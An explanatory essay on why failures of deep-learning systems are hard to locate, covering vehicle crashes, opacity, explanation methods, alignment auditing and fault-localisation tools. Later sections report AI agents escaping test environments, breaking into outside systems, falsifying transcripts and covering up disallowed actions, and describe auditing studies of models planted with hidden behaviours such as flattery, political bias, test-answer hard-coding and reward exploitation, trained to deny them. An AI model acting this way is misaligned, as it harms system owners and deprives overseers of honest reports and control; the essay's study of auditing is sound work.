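# Why failures of deep-learning systems are hard to locate, and what this means for verification, validation and responsibility

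## What it means to locate a failure

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers that a computer adjusted using examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Deep-learning systems, which contain one or more large neural networks, steer cars, read medical scans and write software. When one of these systems fails, the people who built it often cannot say which part failed, what triggered the failure or who should be held responsible. Engineers have decades of practice in tracing failures of ordinary software, but much of the difficulty with neural networks arises because they do not meet the conditions that this practice depends on.

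### A crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own experimental driving system in the car, and a safety operator was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and published the timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

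Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her "vehicle". Over the next four seconds or so, the label based on lidar, a laser scanner, switched among "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", but was never "pedestrian". At each switch the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would either stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. A rule that Uber had added out of concern about false alarms then delayed braking for one second. Even then the software did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only when hard braking could prevent the collision entirely. The car hit her at 39 mph.

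The *failure* is the event, in this case the car not braking for a person in the road. A *fault* is a defect in code, data, settings, model or design that makes such an event possible, such as the rule that discarded the tracking record. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, is a standard source for this vocabulary. It puts an *error* between the two, meaning a wrong internal state (here, the wrong predicted path) that may or may not produce a failure. A fault can therefore sit in a system for a long time without causing harm. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The paper also defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, which is a useful warning that identifying a fault requires someone's judgment.

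*Localisation* is finding where in a system the fault lies. *Attribution* is identifying which fault, data point, component or step caused a given failure, and to what degree. *Responsibility* concerns which people or companies must answer for what happened. In law and everyday speech "fault" often means blame, but engineers use it only to mean the defect.

Verification and validation are supposed to catch faults before they do damage. *Verification* checks that a system meets its *specification*, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check the system against. *Validation* checks that the system does what its users need in the conditions where they use it. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, but its software was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could therefore have passed verification and failed validation.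 Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, take this to be a general feature of accidents. They argue that a system can cause an accident while every *component* (a part with its own inputs and outputs) works as specified.

### How an engineer debugs an ordinary program

*Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems* (Santhanam, Farchi and Pankratius, 2019) describes how programmers traditionally divide a program into units with clear boundaries and known expected behaviour. A bug is by definition a departure from that behaviour. Uber's tracking fault suits this approach, so suppose an engineer sets out to find it.

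1. She reproduces the failure by feeding the recorded sensor data back into the software until the same wrong prediction appears. This assumes that somebody kept the data and that the same inputs give the same result.
2. She compares the behaviour with the specification, which might require that every predicted path make use of the object's earlier positions. This assumes that the document exists and settles what the right output was for this particular input.
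3. She narrows the search. The positions leaving the sensors are right and the path reaching the steering software is wrong, so the defect lies in between. If each check rules out half of the remaining code, about twenty checks reduce a million lines to one. The assumption is that values in the middle of the program mean something to a reader, and that the defect sits in one small place.
4. She changes the lines, so that the software keeps the tracking record when a label changes. This assumes that she can tell what else the edit will affect.
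5. She tests again, on the failed run and on a stock of older cases. This assumes that passing those tests is good evidence about the cases nobody tried.

Uber changed its software in this way after the crash. Many ordinary programs, especially large ones that run many processes at once, violate at least one of the assumptions, but the assumptions hold often enough for the method to work.

The last two steps amount to a *counterfactual test*, a check of whether the failure would still have happened if one thing had been different. If the replayed run gives the correct result with only those lines changed, the failure depended on them.

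### How developers make a neural network

A developer starts with an *architecture*, the fixed plan of the calculation. In a simple network the plan is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by certain numbers, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. For a whole layer this reads

h = σ(Wx + b)

where x is the list of inputs, σ is the fixed curve, and W and b hold the adjustable numbers, loosely called the *weights*. A small network has thousands of weights and the largest have hundreds of billions or more.

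Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They begin as small random values (*random initialisation*), because units that started out identical would receive identical corrections and would never come to differ. The developer then supplies *training data*, which for a car's perception network might be millions of images that people have labelled "pedestrian", "bicycle" and so on. A *loss function* turns each mistake into a number. One common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right label. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. For each batch of examples the training program works out how the loss L would change with each weight w, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

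w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. After thousands or millions of such steps, the developer stops and tests the network on labelled examples it was not trained on.

A deep-learning system still contains some ordinary code, which describes the architecture, the loss and the update, and may be quite short. An engineer can debug that code using the five steps above. But as Santhanam and colleagues point out, a model whose code contains no errors may still be unfit for its purpose.

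### Which steps still work

Of the steps in locating a failure, reproducing it carries over best to deep-learning systems. Santhanam and colleagues call the outputs of these systems non-deterministic, which is true of a chatbot that draws its words partly at random but less so of a perception network. Once trained, a perception network with the same weights and input gives the same output, apart from small differences in arithmetic between chips. Investigators more often lack the *trace*, the recorded sequence of steps the system took during the run.

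The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes from early 2024 that show how recorded data helps investigators locate a failure. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit a stopped vehicle at over 70 mph without braking. In Philadelphia, the car's BlueCruise module kept two seconds of data from before the crash, which showed that the combined radar and camera system registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, with too little confidence to request emergency braking. In San Antonio, the module recorded nothing about the crash, perhaps because it lost power, as Ford suggested. Investigators there could not establish what each sensor had registered or how confident the system had been. No federal rule required Ford to record this data.

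Comparing a system's behaviour with a specification works even less well. Santhanam and colleagues write that "data is the new specification" and conclude that deep learning has no simple definition of a bug. That goes a little far, because developers do set requirements, such as a minimum accuracy on test images, as Santhanam and colleagues themselves recommend. But such a requirement applies to the average, so a network that must be right on 99% of images can be wrong about this woman on this road and still meet it. One failure therefore does not by itself establish a fault. Training also produces *emergent behaviour*, meaning behaviour that nobody specified, and interactions between components can produce it too.

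*Opacity* makes it hard to narrow the search. A system is opaque to a person who cannot see or cannot understand how it works. The engineer can print every value in the middle of a network, but she gets thousands of numbers with no names attached. The defect may be in the training data rather than the network's code, such as wrong labels or too few pictures of people walking with bicycles. The NTSB's timeline of the Tempe crash lists each label and when it changed, but does not explain why the classifier's output was "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds before impact and "other" at 1.5. The faults that investigators could describe exactly, such as the discarded record, were in hand-written rules outside the classifier.

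Because a network has no faulty line of code to edit, developers usually repair it by adding examples and training further, which can change every weight. Santhanam and colleagues repeat a slogan from earlier work on machine learning, "Change Anything - Changes Everything". The slogan also applies to *entanglement* between components, where changing one alters how well the others work. Retraining also makes the counterfactual test harder to interpret. If a developer trains a new network from scratch with the extra pictures and it gets the old case right, the cause may be the pictures or the new random starting values. To find out which, she would have to train several networks with the pictures and several without, which is expensive for a large model. Even if the new network gets the old case right, it may have become worse at something else.

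### Who supplies the parts

So far, one engineer has had access to the whole system. A product usually passes through several companies before it is finished, and any of them can introduce a fault.

| Party | What it contributes | An example of a fault that could enter there |
|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | Recordings and their labels | People pushing bicycles labelled as cyclists |
| Model developer | Architecture, training and finished weights | Too few night scenes in the training data |
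| Chip and compiler maker | The processor, and the compiler that translates the network into instructions for it | A translation that changes some outputs |
| Integrator | The complete system, assembled from several suppliers' components | A confidence threshold set too high for braking |
| Operator | Day-to-day use, by a fleet company or a driver | Settings unsuited to the road |

The evidence about a failure is scattered across companies, as the parts are. In Tempe, Uber integrated the system and operated the car, but Volvo had built the vehicle and Velodyne the lidar. Ford's cars used maps from an outside firm, and to read the data from the driver-monitoring camera, the NTSB needed help from Ford and the camera system's vendor, as well as a tool that is not on sale.

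### Three questions

The question "what went wrong?" combines at least three questions that people often treat as one: where the fault is, what caused this particular failure, and who is responsible for it.

The question of where the fault is concerns the system, and it can have an answer even if no accident ever happens. The answer depends on the standard we apply. Ford designed its cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because it feared sudden braking for signs and bridges. This behaviour is correct by the standard of Ford's design, but a driver who expected the car to stop for a stalled vehicle would call it a defect. According to the NTSB, the owner's manual did not specifically mention the limit.

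What caused this failure concerns a single event, and several things can pass the counterfactual test at once. Uber's system switched off Volvo's own automatic braking whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated the Tempe crash with that braking active, in 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product, so the figure is probably flattering. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the woman or soften the impact, and it named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. That took 20 months. (Where either of two causes would have been enough alone, the simple test picks out neither.)

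Claims about how different software would have changed the outcome tend to be vaguer. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes of Teslas using the company's self-driving feature in conditions such as glare. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the software that detects poor visibility "may have affected" three of the crashes if it had been installed at the time.

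Sometimes a record settles much of the causal question without anyone looking for a fault. After a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside, the driver told police that the self-driving software was on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reported the NTSB's finding that the driver had overridden the software by pushing hard on the accelerator.

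Regulators, courts and contracts determine who is responsible for a failure, and a finding of cause does not settle the question. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. In the Philadelphia case, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol and distraction. It found that her speed, about 27 mph over the limit, and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run that fast were contributing factors. Shepardson reported that Ford noted the driver's impairment and said it would take the recommendations seriously. The regulator still had three investigations of BlueCruise open.

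## What makes a neural network opaque

Opacity is a relation between a system and a person, so the same network can be more opaque to some people than to others. Suppose a car's perception network mislabels a pedestrian. The engineer who trained the network has full access to it. An accident investigator may have only the log the manufacturer provides, and a juror may hear an expert explain that log and still not follow it.

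The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a widely used definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know every element of the process that is relevant to knowing whether its result is sound. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know them all, given human limits. Opacity that is not essential can end when the person learns the mathematics or obtains the files. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to us, because the calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to follow.

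Few engineers know every relevant element of any large program, so by this standard most big software is opaque to each person who works on it. What counts as relevant also depends on the person and the task. In Humphreys's example, one mathematician needs to see a step in a proof that another finds trivial. Similarly, an engineer looking for one fault may need to know much less than the whole program.

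Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers Humphreys's definition too narrow, and Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from people's limitations. For tracing failures, it still helps to treat opacity as a relation between a system and a person, because the person tracing a failure can use only what they can see and understand.

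### Secrecy, expertise and scale

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in a 2016 article on machine learning. The first is secrecy, where a company or government hides the system. The second is lack of expertise, where a person can look at the system but cannot read its code or mathematics. The third comes from the scale and form of learned models, and it remains even for an expert with full access.

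Reading all the weights in a 70-billion-weight model at one per second would take more than 2,200 years. The way a network represents information is probably a bigger obstacle than its size. The values in ordinary code stand for recognisable things, such as a speed or a position, but a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, and a single concept is often spread over many units. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

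A model developer mostly faces scale and form, since it has the weights and employs the experts. An integrator that buys a finished model usually faces secrecy as well, and may lack expertise. A court can face all three problems. A judge can order a company to disclose its files, and the parties can hire expert witnesses, but neither step makes the weights readable.

How much an auditor can examine depends on the access the developer grants. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' own written reasoning and a message board.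 They could not put new questions to the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Henry concludes that the model looked unreadable because nobody had read it. He seems right about access, but he concedes that the tools for reading such an episode are new. Even with full access, the investigators would have faced the problem of scale and form.

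### Does opacity make faults impossible to find?

It is tempting to go straight from "the network is opaque" to "its faults cannot be found". Spelled out, the argument needs something like these premises:

1. Nobody, however expert, understands how a large trained network gets from its input to its output.
2. When a system containing such a network fails, the fault lies in the network.
3. Nobody can find a fault in a process without understanding how it gets from input to output.

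The first premise is roughly true today, though researchers partly understand some networks. The second is often false, as Uber's hand-written rules showed in Tempe.

The third premise is the crucial one. People have always dealt with processes whose inputs and outputs they could see without seeing the steps between. An essay on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) gives the example of our own brains, where we can track what goes into and comes out of many processes that we have no access to. Similarly, an engineer can run a counterfactual test on a network without looking inside it, by changing one thing in the input, running the network again and seeing whether the output changes.

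Such a test can reveal what triggers a failure, but not which weights or training examples caused it. Whether that counts as finding the fault depends on what the engineer wants to do next. It may be enough to decide whether to withdraw a model, but it is less helpful for repairing one without breaking something else.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of whether secrecy is the main obstacle to understanding a network, because it uses Llama 3.3 70B, a language model whose weights are public. The researchers trained 56 versions of the model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version flattered every user, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the versions learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of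 them not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

The researchers then had an AI agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. A second AI model wrote many varied openings of plain text, the target continued them outside the usual chat format, and the agent read the results. Tools that looked inside the model helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models to audit, but on models that had undergone the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

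These results count against the third premise, because the agent often identified a fault in a network that it did not understand. They also show that publishing a network's weights does not guarantee that its faults will be found, since even with the best tool the agent missed the behaviour in about two runs out of five. Both figures need some caution. Ten guesses per run is generous, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise on their own. But Haiku 4.5 was a small model, and a stronger investigator might use the same tools better.

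Faults can be slow to diagnose even in readable code, so illegible weights are not the only thing that makes failures of deep-learning systems hard to locate. In August and September 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, took weeks to trace a drop in the quality of Claude's answers to three overlapping bugs that produced different symptoms on different hardware. The bugs were in serving software that Anthropic's engineers could access and had the expertise to read.

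### Early tests of explanation methods

Many of the early tools for making networks less opaque were *feature attribution* methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For an image, the scores form a heat map. Such a map exposes a fault if it shows that a network labels an animal "wolf" because of the snow behind it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, deliberately introduced faults to test whether model explanations could reveal them. They pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. The network learned the backgrounds, and could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures with no animal.

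The heat maps from 15 attribution methods did show this fault. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, all of them scored at least 0.78 against a lenient version of the correct map. A stricter version put all the weight on the background behind the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against this version, and two scored below 0.1.

The methods were worse at revealing other faults. When the researchers flipped the labels on 10% of the training pictures, the heat map for a mislabelled picture looked much like the one from a network that had learned the correct label (similarity 0.73 to 0.99). One family of methods produced maps that did not depend on the weights in the network's upper layers, so they could not reveal a fault there.

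Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to play quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers used the heat maps to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend each network. The network that relied on backgrounds got median ratings of 2 or 3, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound network, and some testers still recommended it. The testers rejected the network trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they saw that its predictions were wrong.

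In that experiment, the researchers knew what fault to look for, but an engineer investigating a real failure usually does not. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines the engineer's situation. A *spurious correlation* is a pattern in the training data that predicts the right answer but has no real connection to it. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, and in one version they stamped a hospital's tag on every image of a child before puberty.

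To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added it to images that the network had placed in other age groups and measured how often the answer switched to "pre-puberty". They called a network spurious if the answer switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10%. They planted a striped pattern and a blurred background in the same way.

Someone who already suspected the tag could use some of the methods to confirm it by examining tagged images. The blur was harder to detect, even for someone looking for it. Someone with no suspicion would examine ordinary images, and on those the explanations from spurious and normal networks were too similar to reveal the problem reliably. Attribution methods also pointed to the planted signal in networks that did not rely on it.

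A study with 200 participants gave a similar result. None of the methods helped people who had not heard about possible spurious signals. Among those who had, the only method that helped was one that measures how much a network's output depends on a concept the user names in advance, and it helped only when the signals were visible.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious correlations. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because, as the same paper notes, there is no generally agreed way to evaluate an explanation.

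A more basic worry is that an explanation can be plausible even when the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which several kinds of explanation method gave plausible accounts of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis showed apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the huge number of comparisons it made. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives.

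### What auditors could find in 2025 and 2026

The explanation methods in those experiments dealt with images. Recent work concentrates on language models and often tests tools with an *auditing game*, in which one team plants a fault and another looks for it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 game by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the fault was a hidden objective to exploit flaws in the scoring used for training. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found it. They also mention a different game, in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough for auditors to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

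People cannot replay the Marks game once they know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents play it many times and reported the results in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). A single agent solved the game in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. The rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Anthropic found that interpretability tools, which read a model's internal values, and a search engine for the training data were key to winning.

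This seems to conflict with AuditBench, where the best tools did not look inside the model. Differences between the two studies could explain this. Only Anthropic's agents could search the training data. Anthropic also tested its agents on the same game it had used to develop them, which may have inflated the result. And in AuditBench, the value of looking inside varied widely between models. One version of Llama expressed hostility to AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation, and the agent spotted this in 1 of 16 runs using chat. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks the model's internal values into features that people can label, and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes those values in words. But with two of the tools that only varied the prompts, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

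Interpretability tools have improved since. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a list of the model's internal values into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the values from the description alone. The better the rebuilt values match the originals, the more information the description must have carried. Agents with this tool did better than the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to that model's training data.

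Anthropic also used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's internal values indicated that it was being tested, but its written output did not mention this. The researchers checked these findings by other methods because the tool's training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions.

A simpler tool, called a lens, uses a fixed calculation at each layer to read out the concepts that a model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a lens that improves on an earlier version mostly by discarding noisy data. In their tests, it showed the intermediate results of a model's reasoning more reliably, although they present the work as preliminary.

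None of these tools gives a complete account of a large model, and two leading groups have stopped making that their main goal. Smith and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. For years that team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but it now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

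One of Lindsey's reasons is that investigators need to know why AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Another is that a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's post sets out priorities, so it is better evidence that developers need these tools than that the tools already work well.

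### What would remain in a legible network

If engineers could correctly label every value in the Tempe car's classifier, they could narrow the search for a fault inside the network as they do in ordinary code. They could see why the output switched between "bicycle" and "other", and they would have a better idea of what a repair might disturb. These steps are difficult today because the network is opaque.

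Labels on the values would leave several other difficulties unsolved. Uber's tracking rule was already readable, and it still stayed in the software until after the crash. Labels would not supply a specification for that input or recover the data that the Ford in San Antonio failed to record. They would show what the network had learned, but investigators would still need the training data to trace this to particular examples.

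Even with labels to read, an investigator has to think of the right hypothesis. One model in AuditBench cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder gave a direct clue by flagging features related to the format of programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In the X-ray experiment, too, explanations were more useful for confirming a suspicion than for suggesting one. More capable investigators may make better use of such clues, even if the network stays the same.

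Some recent incidents at Anthropic involved both legible and illegible faults. In July 2026 the company reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models reached the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it also took unauthorised actions. Anthropic blames poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A legible network would let investigators look for those two tendencies directly, but it would not help them find the misconfiguration.

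## Finding the fault in a single network

A trained network has no faulty line to edit, but the fault may lie in the ordinary code and settings that produced its weights. Cao, Wen and colleagues (2022) argue in *DeepFD* that developers should look there. Knowing which units malfunction does not tell a developer what to change, and adjusting those units by hand can leave the real defect in the training program.

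### Where a fault can sit

In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues catalogued faults that developers had encountered in practice. They read 1,059 forum discussions, bug reports and code changes involving three popular *frameworks* (libraries of ready-made code for building networks), and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. This gave them 92 types of fault. They then asked another 21 developers which groups of faults they had encountered, and how much effort it took to find and fix them.

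| Where the fault sits | Example | Developers who had met it | Of those, share who rated the effort high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture as a whole | Too many or too few layers | 81% | 19% |
| Activation function (the fixed curve in each unit) | A curve that does not suit the task | 43% | 11% |
| Hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) | A learning rate, the step size η, that is too large | 86% | 44% |
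| Loss function | A loss that favours one class and neglects the others | 65% | 31% |
| Data preparation | Inputs left unscaled | 86% | 33% |
| Contents of the training data | Wrong labels | 95% | 78% |
| Training process | Poor management of memory | 68% | 54% |
| Shapes of the arrays passed between steps | Rows and columns swapped | 67% | 0% |
| Calls to the framework | A call missing or in the wrong place | 67% | 21% |

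With so few respondents, small differences in this table mean little, but the gap between array shapes and training data is large. A wrong shape usually stops the program with an error message, whereas bad data lets training finish but produces a network that is worse than it should be. Some data format faults also produce no error message. One interviewee had loaded data with its channels in the wrong position, and the program still ran.

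The mix of faults differed between the written sources and the interviews. Wrong array shapes came up 21 times in the written sources and 5 times in interviews, while a shortage of training data came up 14 times, always in interviews. Researchers test fault-finding tools largely on programs from forums, so their tests probably over-represent faults that are easy to describe in a forum question.

The taxonomy covers misuse of a framework but not defects in the framework itself. In *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software*, Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024) name the framework as one of three main places where root causes lie, along with the program's code and the training data.

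### How four tools search for it

Four tools from 2021 and 2022 look for these faults automatically, and they work in quite different ways.

*DeepDiagnosis* (Wardat, Dantas Cruz and colleagues, 2021) monitors a network during training. The developer adds a short function that records weights, outputs, losses and *gradients* (the ∂L/∂w terms that determine how far each weight moves), and the tool compares these records with fixed thresholds for eight symptoms. It reports a "dead node" problem, for instance, if more than 70% of the units in a layer output zero, and a "vanishing gradient" if the average size of the gradients falls below 0.0000001. When it detects a symptom, it stops training and uses a decision tree with 24 rules to choose one of seven suggestions, such as changing the learning rate or the loss function.

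The last step involves some guesswork, because one symptom can have several causes. Dead nodes, for example, can result from a bad learning rate, bad starting weights or a large negative constant in the layer. The tool checks the most common cause first. In its developers' own test on 53 faulty programs, it identified 46 as faulty, located the fault in 34 and suggested the right change for 28.

One of their examples is a program meant to sort inputs into two classes using a single output unit. Its author had finished the network with *softmax*, a function that turns a list of outputs z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

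pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

With only one output, softmax is e^(z₁)/e^(z₁), which is always 1, so the network gives the same answer whatever its weights are. An earlier tool, *DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021), reported only a numerical error in layer 7. DeepDiagnosis reported the same error and correctly recommended changing the activation function in layer 8.

*UMLAUT* (Schoop, Huang and Hartmann, 2021) is a tool for people with little experience of neural networks that automatically checks their programs against ten rules of thumb drawn from lecture notes, textbooks and experts' blogs. Some checks inspect the network before training, for example for a missing softmax where the loss function expects one. Others run after each pass through the training data and raise an alarm if the inputs fall outside the range −1 to 1, if the learning rate is above 0.01 or below 10⁻⁷,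 or if accuracy on held-out examples is suspiciously high. Each alarm comes with an explanation and often a suggested line of code. In a study with 15 participants, people found and fixed significantly more bugs with UMLAUT than without it. Its developers acknowledge that the rules do not suit every program and can raise false alarms.

*Automatic Fault Detection for Deep Learning Programs Using Graph Transformations* (Nikanjam, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2021) presents Neuralint, a tool that checks a program without running it. Neuralint converts the source code into a graph, with nodes for components such as the layers, the loss function and the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights). Each of its 23 rules describes a pattern that should not occur in the graph. When the tool finds a match, it attaches a fault code to that spot. One rule catches a network whose weights all start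 at the same value, and another catches the softmax mistake above.

Reading the code is fast, but it cannot show whether the learning rate suits the data or whether the data is good. In addition, nine of the rules concern inefficient design rather than outright error. One requires the number of filters in an image network to grow from layer to layer, but a network can break that rule and still work.

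DeepFD learns what faults look like from networks that its developers broke on purpose:

1. Cao and colleagues took 233 working models and planted up to five kinds of fault in each: an unsuitable loss function, optimiser or activation function, a bad learning rate, or too little training.
2. They trained the models repeatedly and kept a broken version as an example of a fault only if its accuracy was worse by a statistically significant margin.
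3. During training they recorded 20 measures, such as how often the loss went up. They summarised each with eight statistics, including its average and its variance, which gave 160 numbers per model.
4. They trained three standard classifiers to predict the planted faults from those numbers.
5. Given a new program, DeepFD trains the network several times, reports every fault that any of the three classifiers predicts, and searches the code for the lines that set the values in question.

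DeepFD pools its classifiers' predictions, so it misses fewer faults but raises more false alarms. It can recognise only the kinds of fault that were planted in its training examples.

### Comparing the tools

Each team had tested its tool on its own collection of programs and by its own standard. Cao and colleagues, for example, counted a diagnosis as correct if it named at least one of a program's faults. *An empirical study of fault localisation techniques for deep neural networks* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested all four tools on the same 33 faulty models. Sixteen contained real faults from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and the code-sharing site GitHub. The other 17 contained faults that a separate program had planted in working networks.

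They scored the tools on two measures. *Recall* is the share of the true faults that the tool reports, and *precision* is the share of the tool's reports that are true:

recall = (true faults reported) / (all true faults)
precision = (true faults reported) / (all faults reported)

In one example from the DeepFD paper, a forum user's network was stuck at about 50% accuracy, and the program had three known faults: the learning rate, the loss function and too little training. DeepFD reported all three and also the activation function, so its recall was 3/3, or 1, and its precision was 3/4, or 0.75.

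Most results in the comparison were much worse. Measured against a single accepted repair for each model, DeepFD had the best average recall, at 0.33. The paper's headline precision is 0.21, though Neuralint did slightly better, at 0.23. DeepFD's lead in recall is doubtful because it can report a faulty activation function without identifying the layer. When Humbatova and colleagues left out the five models where this mattered, DeepFD's recall fell to 0.20, about the same as Neuralint and UMLAUT at 0.19. Nine of the 16 real faults also came from the collection DeepFD's developers had used to design it.

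The scores for UMLAUT and DeepDiagnosis, on the other hand, are probably too high, because Humbatova and colleagues removed some misleading suggestions before scoring that a developer using the tools would have had to read. UMLAUT advised adding softmax to the last layer in 31 of the 33 models, though 61% of those models already had it there. DeepDiagnosis often made the same mistake.

### When two repairs both work

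A tool that scores low against a single accepted repair is not necessarily wrong, because a network can have more than one good repair. Suppose a small network for telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones gets 55% of photos right, barely better than guessing. Its three hidden layers (the layers between input and output) use the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped activation function, and its learning rate is 0.001. Raising the learning rate to 0.1 brings accuracy up to 92%. So does keeping the old learning rate and replacing the sigmoid with *ReLU*, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

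Both repairs counteract small gradients in the early layers. Each training step moves a weight by η × ∂L/∂w. The slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, and the gradient for a weight in the first layer includes one such slope for each of the three hidden layers. The slopes alone shrink the gradient by a factor of at least 4³ = 64, so the early layers barely learn. A larger η compensates for the small gradient. ReLU avoids most of the shrinkage because its slope is 1 for positive inputs.

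Both changes pass the counterfactual test, so the test does not identify which setting was the fault. The best description is probably that the two settings did not work together, and that either could have worked with a different choice for the other. The engineer may still have grounds for choosing one. If her notes show that she meant to type 0.1, the learning rate was the mistake. If her team has a policy against sigmoids in hidden layers, the activation function was. Either answer depends on somebody's intentions or standards, which are not in the network. UMLAUT's thresholds would not help her either, since they allow a learning rate of 0.001 and would raise an alarm about the repaired network's rate of 0.1.

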